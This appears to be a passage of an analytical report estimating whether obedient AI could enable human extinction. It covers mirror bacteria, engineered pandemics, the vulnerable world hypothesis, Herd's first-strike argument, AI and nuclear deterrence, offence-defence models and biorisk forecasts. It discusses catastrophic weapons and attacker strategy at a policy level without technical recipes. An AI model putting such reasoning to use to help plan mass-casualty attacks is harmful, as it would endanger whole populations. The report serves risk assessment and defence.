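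Some people may also resist an infection that kills almost everyone else. Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control its rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years, milder strains had become common and the rabbits had begun to evolve resistance. Australia still has many rabbits. But humans breed much more slowly, and an attacker could release a second pathogen.

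Survivors would then have to live without the society that had fed them. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez considered disasters that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people. She thought direct extinction was unlikely even in the last case, though she was less sure about that one. She reasoned that stored food and goods would give a small population time to relearn farming, fishing and hunting, and that survivors would live in many separate groups, so some could survive even if others died out.

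Arithmetic supports her view of the very long run. A population of 5,000 that grew by only 0.1% a year would pass one million in about 5,300 years. To meet the million-year definition of unrecoverable collapse, something would have to prevent recovery for nearly two hundred times as long.

Less optimistic writers doubt that the conditions for such growth would last. Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, has compared civilisation to a ladder whose rungs fall away as people climb it. A Roman farmer could go on farming after the empire fell, but few people in a modern city know how to grow food. Later generations would also have less coal and oil that is easy to extract, which they would need to industrialise again. The RAND team adds that a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so it could die out long after the attack. This objection is much stronger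 if the survivors number in the thousands than if there are millions of them on several continents.

### Technologies nobody has invented yet

Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima less than seven years later. A 1937 list of the most dangerous weapons would have left out the worst one, the atomic bomb. Capable AI could shorten the time between a discovery and a weapon by doing the work of many expert researchers at once, so a list made today may go out of date even faster.

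In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, but it keeps drawing and cannot put a ball back. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. This turned out to be physically impossible, but only by luck.

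Bostrom's urn metaphor is a good reason not to treat RAND's three scenarios as a complete list. But it gives no estimate of how many devastating technologies remain to be discovered, and most of them would not cause extinction. Bostrom counts a technology as devastating if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or causes a comparable economic loss, so it could meet that threshold and still leave seven billion people alive.

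An attacker could also combine existing technologies, so no single one would have to kill everybody. The RAND team accepts that a capable attacker might do this and that it would raise the probability of extinction. The size of the increase depends on whether the same people survive each attack. Suppose three attacks each kill 99% of those still alive. If survival is a matter of luck each time, about 8,300 people remain. But if one person in a thousand lives somewhere that none of the attacks can reach, more than 8 million survive, and a fourth attack of the same kind would not change that. To cause extinction, some of the attacks would have to reach the people that the others miss.

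Combined attacks also take more organisation. The group would have to prepare several weapons in secret and keep working while the first attack destroyed the transport, power and communications it needed for the others. AI could do much of the planning, but the damage would still hinder the attackers.

### Mirror bacteria

The most specific challenge to these barriers comes from biology. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that a bacterium with all of these reversed could threaten people, animals and plants across the world. Some of the 38 scientists had long hoped to create such an organism, and most had at first doubted that it could pose a major risk.

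No mirror bacterium exists, and evolution could not turn an ordinary one into its mirror image. If a laboratory made one, other organisms would have trouble attacking it. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and mirror-image shapes would not fit. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce inside it, and the tiny predators that eat them could not digest it properly. Unchecked growth inside the body can be lethal even without toxins. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans".

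Isolation would protect people much less from mirror bacteria than it does from influenza. An island can turn away ships, but Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, expect that animals and ocean currents could also carry the bacteria. Once the bacteria lived in soil and water, they could infect people repeatedly. They would keep spreading without anyone directing them, unlike in RAND's scenario, where the attacker had to survive the collapse and hunt down the last communities.

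Amphibian declines are a partial precedent for extinction by disease. Scheele and colleagues (2019), in *Science*, linked one fungal disease, chytridiomycosis, to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species and the presumed extinction of 90. The fungus infects many hosts, so it can persist in a hardy species while it wipes out a vulnerable one. Still, most of the declining species have survived, and humans, unlike frogs, can filter their water and treat one another.

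Mirror bacteria also weaken one of RAND's more reassuring conclusions, that extinction would not be plausible unless someone intended it. A laboratory might create them out of curiosity or to manufacture drugs, then release them by accident. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, an account of symposia in Japan, describes a lecture on the possible benefits of mirror organisms, including new medicines and materials. An obedient AI could help with such a project even though nobody involved intended harm.

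### Doubts about the mirror-life warning

Some scientists think the warning undervalues the body's defences. Dr Perrin, quoted by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), wanted more discussion of how the immune system might respond and of the many drugs available. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, note that some natural bacteria have coats containing mirror-form amino acids, and that a vaccine based on one such coat produced antibodies. They conclude that the immune system would not be completely defenceless, but that relying on this partial defence would be far from ideal. They judge that the risks of creating mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits.

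The same mismatch would handicap the bacterium. Experts at a British government roundtable, reported in the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), said it might be unable to do some of the things that let ordinary bacteria cause disease, such as invading cells. They did not know how far this would offset its ability to escape immunity. It would also have trouble feeding, because most sugars in nature have the wrong handedness for it. Cooper and Sweere agree that this would slow its growth, but argue that soil, water and living tissue contain enough nutrients without handedness to sustain it.

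Cooper and Sweere point to two inherited disorders that each disable part of the immune response to suggest how bad infections might be. Both disorders kill at least 40% of patients despite intensive treatment, and a mirror bacterium would probably escape more of the immune system than either one disables. However, these patients face ordinary microbes that are well adapted to infecting people, so the comparison could overstate or understate the danger. Even a 90% death rate would leave a very large number of people alive, though they might later die from another infection or from lack of food.

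Some existing antibiotics should work against mirror bacteria, but antibiotics usually need help from the patient's immune system, and nobody could treat whole ecosystems. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) concludes that protecting all the affected species would probably be impossible. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises the American government to treat countermeasures as "constrained contingencies" and to concentrate on prevention.

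There is still time to prevent the creation of mirror life, though perhaps not much. Adamala and colleagues thought in 2024 that the ability to create it was probably at least a decade away, and Cooper and Sweere consider it plausible within the next few decades. *Biological risk from the mirror world* also put it decades away, but did not account for any large acceleration of biology by AI. That is a major omission here because this report's question assumes capable AI. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, widening the range of people who might try.

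The warnings show that mirror bacteria could plausibly cause a global catastrophe, but not that everyone would die. A few thousand people might survive in shelters with filtered air and clean water, growing food under cover. Nobody has shown whether they could do this for generations.

### What each side would have to show

Anyone arguing that AI-assisted weapons could kill everyone has to identify something that could reach the last isolated groups and overcome their defences, and explain what would keep it working after its users are dead. A long list of ways to kill billions is not enough. Mirror bacteria are the best candidate so far because they might do all of this by themselves. The case that they could kill everyone would be much stronger if researchers showed that the available nutrients can support harmful growth in a wide range of environments and hosts. Cooper and Sweere suggest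 studying how ordinary bacteria grow on mirror-image nutrients, which would provide evidence without anyone making a mirror organism.

Humanity's numbers and dispersion protect it well against explosions but much less well against an organism that lives in the soil. For such an organism, a sceptic would have to show that some other barrier holds, for example that immune defences that do not depend on molecular handedness can clear the infection, or that shelters could support a population large enough to recover. No experiment could rule out a deadly enough technology that has not yet been invented, so there the sceptic can only argue that such weapons are rare or that defences would arrive in time.

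Even a rare weapon of this kind could account for most of the extinction risk. Suppose that 95 out of every 100 global catastrophes are wars and ordinary epidemics, each with a 1% chance of escalating to extinction, and that the other five involve something that spreads by itself through the environment, each with a 30% chance. The overall probability of escalation is then about 2.5%, and those five catastrophes account for about three-fifths of it. The superforecasters' figures for engineered pathogens imply an escalation probability of only 1.3%, but they made those forecasts in 2022, two years before the warning about mirror life. Anyone who finds that warning credible has a reason to estimate a higher probability than the superforecasters did.

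## Who would cause it: hostile individuals, rival states and war

Even a weapon that could reach the last isolated survivors needs someone to build it. If AI only does what people want, that person either intends a disaster or causes one by mistake. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) sees the fundamental danger in the power that superintelligent AI would give people and in lower barriers to dangerous technology, rather than in AI escaping control. He argues that many people find rogue AI implausible and wrongly dismiss existential risk along with it.

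### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's 2019 paper, which compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, also describes the conditions under which a black ball would be fatal. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop a small group from doing something that nearly everyone opposes. No authority can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly for it.

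Bostrom considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes several ways a world could be vulnerable.

| Bostrom's name | How devastation comes about | Who causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | A weapon is so destructive and so easy to use that a few people are enough | Individuals and small groups |
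| Safe first strike | Powerful actors can devastate the world and have a reason to do so | Mainly states |
| Worse global warming | Very many people each do slight damage, which adds up | Nearly everyone |
| Surprising strangelets | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody notices in time | Its inventors, by mistake |

Experts can create danger by mistake, as they did in Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Capable AI that honestly checked their work might have caught the error. But people with such help would also try many more untried things, so the number of dangerous mistakes could rise or fall.

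### How rare is the wish to kill everyone?

Bostrom reasons that people are so varied that, for any action, however self-defeating, some small fraction of them would choose it. His argument doesn't show that this fraction is large enough to matter. If it were one in a hundred billion, probably no such person would be alive today.

The evidence consists mostly of individual cases. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that expected an apocalyptic war, was wealthy and recruited trained scientists. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop, but used a harmless vaccine strain. Two years later its members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. A capable and obedient AI could have told the group what was wrong with its anthrax. But Aum expected its followers to survive the war, so it is a better example of a group that wanted to kill a great many people than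 of one that wanted to kill everyone.

Airline pilots give a rough idea of how often people who could kill hundreds choose to do so. Since 1982, investigators have blamed about half a dozen airliner crashes on a pilot's deliberate act, or strongly suspected one. In the Germanwings crash of 2015, the co-pilot killed all 150 people on board, including himself. If the world had an average of 200,000 airline pilots over that period, there was a little under one such crash per million pilots per year. Airlines screen their pilots, so the rate among unscreened AI users might be higher. But a pilot can act on an impulse within minutes, while someone who wanted to make a pathogen might have to keep wanting mass death for months or years. And few of these pilots, if any, are likely to have wanted to kill everyone on Earth.

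Martin sees little reason to assume that anyone wants human extinction, so he thinks catastrophes are more likely than deliberate attempts to cause extinction. He gives no count or survey to support this. But an attacker might cause more harm than intended. In one of Martin's stories, a terrorist cell releases an engineered virus in several large cities to break the power of the United States and its allies. It gets out of control and kills more than half the world's population. With a weapon that spreads by itself, a reckless person who wants to hurt one country could be as dangerous as someone who wants everyone dead, and reckless people are much more common.

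### What a tiny chance per person adds up to

A simple model shows why the number of people with access to such a weapon matters so much. Let *p* be the chance that a person with access carries out a successful attack in a given year, *N* the number of people with access and *T* the number of years. If every chance is independent, then:

P(at least one successful attack) = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × T)

If *p* is 1 in 100,000, then 1,000 people over 30 years give a probability of about 26%, and ten people give about 0.3%.

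| People with access for 30 years | If p is 1 in 100,000 | If p is 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 26% |
| 10 million | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Nobody has measured *p*. It combines the chance that a person tries with the chance that the attempt works, so it must be lower than the rate of attempts. It might be close to zero for every weapon a small group could make. Martin found a few dangerous technologies that could spread widely, but none that could cause a global catastrophe without running into a shortage of materials.

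If a successful attack means a global catastrophe, the risk of extinction is lower than 26%, because the catastrophe might not escalate to extinction. The superforecasters' figures for engineered pathogens imply a 1.3% chance of escalation, which would make the risk of extinction over the 30 years about 0.4%. For a weapon with a 30% chance of escalation, the risk would be about 9%.

The model also wrongly assumes independence, because everyone's chance of success depends on the same facts about nature. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the attack is impossible for any small group, and a 10% chance that it is feasible and *p* is 1 in 10,000. The average *p* is still 1 in 100,000, but the probability for 1,000 people falls from 26% to 9.5%, and it stays below 10% however many people have access. For ten people it remains 0.3%. The near-certainties in the lower rows of the table are therefore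 doubtful when it is unclear whether the weapon is possible.

Attackers can also learn from one another. A published method would raise many people's chances of success at once, so several attacks might come close together. That would do more damage than the same attacks spread over decades, since governments and hospitals would have no time to recover between them.

On the other hand, an early attempt would provoke a response. Suppose that one attempt in ten succeeds, and that 1,000 people make about three attempts in 30 years. If the first attempt leads governments to cut the number of people with access from 1,000 to ten, the probability of a successful attack falls from 26% to about 10%, nearly all of it from the first attempt. But governments can respond only if someone notices the attempt, and the Japanese police did not find out about Aum's anthrax release until after the subway attack.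 Governments would also find it hard to take back an AI model that people had already copied to their own computers.

The number of people with access will probably grow. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, explain that as development costs fall, more groups can reproduce a given AI capability. Suppose ten people have access at first and the number doubles every three years. The probability of a successful attack within 30 years is again about 26%, the same as if 1,000 people had access throughout, but half of the expected attacks fall in the last three years. The first decade or two would look safe, which would be little evidence that the third would be. Heim and Pilz add that lower costs also help the biggest investors stay ahead, so by the time a small group has a dangerous capability, its opponents should have something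 better. Whether that lead is enough to prevent an attack depends on what defenders can do with it.

### Seth Herd's argument that the worst actor wins

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd argues that obedient AI could itself be a weapon that too many people have. He expects the first capable AI to take orders from its owners, partly because people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's. He also thinks obedience is easier to build than good values, since people can correct an obedient system's mistakes as they go. This report considers AI that does what people ask, so his premise that AI will be obedient holds by definition.

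Herd next assumes that nobody stops such AI from spreading. Stopping it would take a "pivotal act", a decisive step that keeps anyone else from building a rival system. If AI improves fairly slowly, its first owners would have to break into competitors' computers, sabotage their projects and then monitor the world for new ones. The attempt might fail or start a nuclear war. Company executives might not dare to try. Governments are more likely to try, but their attempts are also more likely to end in a nuclear war.

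Herd thinks that with many such systems in the world, whoever attacks first will probably win. An owner could order an AI to hide underground or even away from Earth, build factories that make more factories, improve itself and invent new weapons. Herd compares the owners' position to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if nobody attacked. Fear of retaliation can keep the peace in a repeated game, but here the loser would have no chance to retaliate.

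The most ruthless owner therefore tends to prevail. Decent people hesitate to risk mass death, but someone who wants to rule the world or remake it for religious reasons may not. Herd concludes that extinction and permanent dystopia are both possible.

He acknowledges that humanity has survived a similar standoff with nuclear weapons, but with only nine nuclear powers. If each owner had a 0.1% chance of attacking in any year, the chance of getting through 30 years without an attack would be 76% with nine owners and 7% with ninety.

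### Replies to Herd, and his change of view

One commenter objected that Herd can't claim both that the first attacker would win and that a pivotal act is too hard. To hold on to victory, the attacker would have to stop everyone else from building AI that could displace them, which is itself a pivotal act. Herd agreed that the same abilities make both possible, but answered that a feasible pivotal act can still be bloody and dangerous, and that good people might put it off until someone worse did it.

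The objection is strong if the attacker wants to rule afterwards, because they would have to prevent anyone from ever building AI again. It is weaker if the attacker would accept a ruined world, because crippling every rival once is easier, and extinction requires only that destruction.

Another commenter doubted that attackers have such an advantage, since defenders would also have AI and far more resources. Herd replied that a hidden attacker could grow exponentially while more responsible owners held back. Their disagreement is partly about growth rates. Suppose an attacker starts with a thousandth of the defenders' resources and doubles them every month. The attacker catches up in about 11 months if the defenders double their resources once a year, but never catches up if they also double them every month. Herd's argument therefore works only if an attacker grows much faster than everyone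 else and stays hidden for most of a year, or finds a weapon that makes resources unimportant.

A third commenter pointed out that every owner would have superhuman advice. If a race to attack was likely to end in disaster and a cooperative arrangement would be better for most of them, their AI systems would tell them so. Herd accepted this but wasn't sure that such an arrangement exists.

After the discussion, Herd added that the danger now seemed so obvious that the first groups with capable AI would probably try to stop its spread, even at some risk. He also thought humanity could survive with a handful of superintelligent systems under a few governments, though not indefinitely unless they found new ways to cooperate. In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025), he argued that governments will want to control such AI once they see it as a source of power,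 and that American laws on military technology probably already let the United States do so. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives a further reason to expect government control. A company's own government starts with far more force than the company and can monitor it and take it over, but nothing comparable restrains a project that the government runs.

Herd's revised view is more plausible than the original because it no longer requires governments to do nothing while private citizens acquire the means to conquer them. Under the revised view, the risk from lone attackers is lower, but a few very powerful states are left facing one another.

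### How AI could make war more likely

A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead has a reason to attack first. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would do each of them 10 worth of damage. Fighting is then worth 40 to each, so both would prefer to split the territory evenly. Now suppose one state will soon have AI that raises its chance of winning to 90%. It will then insist on at least 80, which leaves at most 20 for the other. The weaker state does better to fight now for 40, unless its rival can make a promise now that it will have to keep once it is stronger.

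Obedient AI does not solve this problem, because the weaker state fears that the AI will obey its rival. Talk of dominance makes the fear worse. Herd has warned that if American intentions seem hostile, foreign powers will have little choice but to race.

AI could also lead to accidental war by leaving leaders less time to think. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. More accurate warning systems would help, but most alarms could still be false. Suppose that on any day the chance of a real attack is one in a million and the chance of a false alarm is one in a thousand. Then only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If AI made false alarms a hundred times rarer, a leader who fired back at every alarm would still be wrong ten times out of eleven. Someone therefore needs time to question an alarm, but the fear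 of losing a very fast war pushes states to remove that time.

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. AI that could analyse vast amounts of sensor data might find the submarines and mobile missiles needed to do so. If a state keeps eight missile submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 90% chance of destroying each one, the attacker has a 43% chance of destroying all eight. A single surviving submarine could still destroy dozens of cities. If the chance for each submarine rises to 99%, the chance of destroying all eight rises to 92%. A leader might be tempted to attack at those odds, and the other side, knowing this, might fire early to avoid losing its weapons.

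Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, also consider the combination of AI and nuclear weapons much more dangerous than autonomous weapons such as armed drones. Given what drones cost and how many of them countries can produce, they think autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term. Their threshold for a global catastrophe is only a million deaths, so their conclusion implies that an existential catastrophe from these weapons is even less likely. They note that many near-term military uses of AI are in areas like logistics and training. However, they were writing about the AI of 2023 and its near successors, and capable AI might make weapons much cheaper to produce.

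### More destructive wars, and Martin's ratings

A technology can make war worse without making it more likely. Martin's example is nuclear weapons a thousand times as powerful as today's largest, which might not raise tensions much but would make any nuclear war more dangerous. He divides the path to catastrophe into five steps: AI becomes able to help with a weapon, someone builds it, a war starts, the war escalates to extremes, and civilisation ends. AI could affect any of the first four, so a forecast that considers only whether war starts would miss any effect on the other three.

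Martin's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, rates several stories from 1 to 10 for plausibility and severity. A severity of 10 means certain existential catastrophe.

| Story | What happens | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 Second War | The United States and China fight over Taiwan with AI-designed weapons worse than nuclear ones | 4 | 9 |
| Catalytic Conflict | A false alarm from an automated system starts a nuclear war between NATO and Russia | 5 | 7 |
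| 21st Century Visigoths | Cheap weapons spread to terrorists, and an engineered virus kills billions | 5 | 8 |

Martin says he based the ratings on intuition and judgement, and he intended them to show which stories deserve more research. If they were probabilities, the 60 Second War alone would have a 36% chance of ending in existential catastrophe, which he does not claim. The severity ratings also fit poorly with his conclusions. He gives the terrorist story an 8, but writes elsewhere that it seems unlikely to lead to existential catastrophe by itself. The ratings are more useful as a ranking, in which war is the greatest danger.

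Martin also acknowledges weak points in the 60 Second War. He thinks a nuclear war would probably not cause extinction, so extinction in the story would require deadlier weapons. Neither country has an obvious reason to use a pathogen that would kill its own people. But states do sometimes build weapons that make little strategic sense. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme for decades despite its doubtful military value.

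The risk of extinction from nuclear weapons depends heavily on how severe a nuclear catastrophe would be. The superforecasters put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and the chance of extinction at 0.074%, which implies a 1.9% chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction. If AI doubled the chance of a catastrophe without making it more likely to escalate, the risk of extinction would rise only to about 0.15%. If new weapons also raised the chance of escalation to extinction from 1.9% to 10%, the risk would be 0.8%.

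### Why deterrence and bargaining might hold

States have chosen not to start preventive wars before. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the bomb. American officials considered striking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. In both cases American officials expected a rival to become much more dangerous. But some people expect the leader in AI to dictate terms to the whole world, which a nuclear-armed rival could not do.

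States have more reason to bargain when a war would destroy more. If war in Fearon's example cost each side 45 instead of 10, fighting now would be worth only 5 to the weaker state, while a later deal could leave it with as much as 55. AI that made both countries much richer would give them more to lose. Uncertainty can also deter an attack, because a leader who doesn't know what a rival's AI has invented can't be sure that a first strike will work. But the same uncertainty might make a frightened leader strike sooner.

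Heads of state would also probably insist on deciding themselves whether to use nuclear weapons. Martin finds it hard to imagine a war so fast that nobody would consult them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* adds that automating military command might reduce the danger in some situations, by making decisions more precise and considered, but speed up escalation in others. AI that reliably obeys would at least stop when told to, if someone gave the order in time.

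These are good reasons to think that most crises between nuclear powers will end without a catastrophe, but they justify less confidence over many decades, because deterrence has to work every time. None of them applies to a terrorist who has no territory to lose.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Herd hopes that the United States and China will limit the spread of capable AI together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. In his 2025 post on government control, he suggests that they could offer other countries a share of the wealth from AI and use surveillance and cyber operations against those that refused. They have so far agreed on much less. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on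 AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

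A communication channel for incidents could help prevent a war that starts with a false alarm, if officials on both sides answer quickly and believe what they hear. Human involvement in military decisions would help in the same cases, but not if a leader wants the war. Neither measure addresses the fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead. Reducing that fear would require limits on AI development that each side could check. The United States and the Soviet Union did not sign the nuclear precedent, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, until 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bomb and six years after the Cuban missile crisis.

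## What cooperative AI does for protection

Very few people want a global catastrophe, so if AI does what people ask, far more of it will be available to prevent one than will be working to cause one. This is the main argument for a low probability. A terrorist group with an obedient AI would face police forces, hospitals and armies with obedient AI of their own, usually better models with far more computing power. If attackers controlled a thousandth of the world's AI, defenders would have 999 times as much expert labour for finding weaknesses, watching for attacks and developing treatments. Defenders could also trust their AI, which they could not do if it had aims of its own.

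Greater resources do not guarantee the defenders' safety, because attackers can choose one target while defenders have to protect them all. Herd's argument that the first attacker wins assumes that such advantages outweigh everything the defenders have, but whether they do depends on the kind of attack.

### How the offence-defence balance changes with scale

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to prevent or survive the attack. A common measure is the ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's that the attacker needs to win. If it takes $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the ratio is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that the ratio can change when both sides spend more. A wall along half a border does little good because invaders go round it, but one along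 the whole border may stop them. In 1940 Germany invaded France through Belgium, going round the fortified Maginot Line. If both countries had been able to spend twice as much, France might have extended the line.

The same reasoning applies to software, where an attacker wants flaws that the defender hasn't found. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and repairs D, each at random. On average the attacker can then use this many:

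usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

The table shows the results for a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker finds as many | Usable flaws if the attacker finds a tenth as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so better tools help the attacker. That changes once the defender can find more than half of the flaws, after which better tools help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. The last column shows that a defender who finds ten times as many flaws as the attacker leaves a tenth as many usable ones as an evenly matched defender would. When the defender finds half of the flaws, that still leaves two or three, and an attacker may need only one.

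The formula assumes that nobody adds new flaws, though programmers add them all the time. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent. If both sides use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

Defenders catch up only if they can eventually cover every point of attack, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that they can do this against missiles. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its missile, 2 of 10 missiles get past 10 interceptors, and 200 of 1,000 get past 1,000. AI that made both missiles and interceptors cheaper would therefore help the attacker.

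Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogen attacks to future work, but the same test is useful there. Nobody can prepare a vaccine against every pathogen someone might design. But the numbers of people who need masks and buildings that need clean air are limited, and both measures work against many airborne pathogens at once.

According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), finding ways to push the balance towards defence is more useful than deciding which side it favours. An overall verdict would also be little help in estimating the risk of extinction, because defenders could stop almost every kind of attack and still fail to stop one weapon that kills everyone.

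### Why software is easier to defend than people

Once a company has fixed a flaw, it can send the fix to millions of computers within hours. If an attack gets through anyway, the victim can disconnect the affected machines and restore them from backups. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) calculates how a defender should divide its spending. When attacks are very cheap, the best plan puts all the additional money into responding faster. In one example, this made the defender's total cost 38% lower than if it could only get better at discovering problems.

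Defenders can also add layers, so that an attacker has to get past several barriers undetected. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each of ten layers, about one attack in a thousand succeeds. If faster AI raises the chance to 60%, about one in 165 does, but four more layers would restore the original protection. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) similarly finds, in a more detailed model, that a small change in relative speed has an exponential effect on how many attacks the defences can withstand, while the number of layers needed to compensate grows only linearly. Defenders can also slow an attacker down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions.

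These methods protect only the organisations that use them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) contrasts companies that pay for the most advanced defences with those that lag behind, and notes that more flaws exist than attackers have had the capacity to exploit. Some badly protected organisations may have escaped attack only because attackers had no time for them, and cheap AI labour would remove that limit.

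In biology, repairs are much slower. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Even if AI had designed the vaccine in a minute, almost all the delay would have remained. Trials had to wait for people to catch the disease, and factories had to make the doses. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

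Institutions can also add delays. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that a key American meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. They suggest that a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice may have been partly responsible. Such delays are especially harmful when a disease spreads exponentially. If 100 people have it and the number of cases doubles every five days, there will be about 100,000 cases after 50 days and 100 million after 100.

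Better AI may not produce a cure at all. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. A lead in AI helps defenders less against these agents than it does in computing, so they need protection that is ready before anyone identifies the pathogen.

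### Forecasts of a man-made epidemic

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt to put numbers on this in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which the Forecasting Research Institute summarises in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimates varied with what they assumed about AI.

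| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, developers would keep their leading models private and make them harder to trick into giving forbidden help. Companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures removed about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline.

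Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By the experts' estimates, the risk was therefore closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%.

A laboratory trial then gave a reason to lower the estimate. The non-profit organisation Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 forecasters had expected 27% with AI and 12% with only the internet. When the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the risk for 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This survey also counted accidents, and epidemics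 that caused $1 trillion in damage. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

The trial used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on biology problems that can be solved at a computer. The remaining obstacle seems to be practical laboratory skill, which may be harder for AI to supply than knowledge.

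Over 30 years, a constant yearly risk of 0.3% gives about a 9% chance of at least one such epidemic, and a yearly risk of 1.5% gives about a 36% chance. Serious harm could therefore be quite likely, but 100,000 deaths is only one person in 83,000. With the tail exponent of 0.5 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed for biological attacks, an epidemic that has killed 100,000 people has about a 0.35% chance of going on to kill everyone. At a yearly risk of 1.5%, the chance of extinction is then about one in 19,000 a year. This is probably too high for ordinary pathogens, because the formula doesn't account for isolated communities and natural resistance, but it might be too low for something like mirror bacteria, which could behave very differently from the pathogens in past epidemics.

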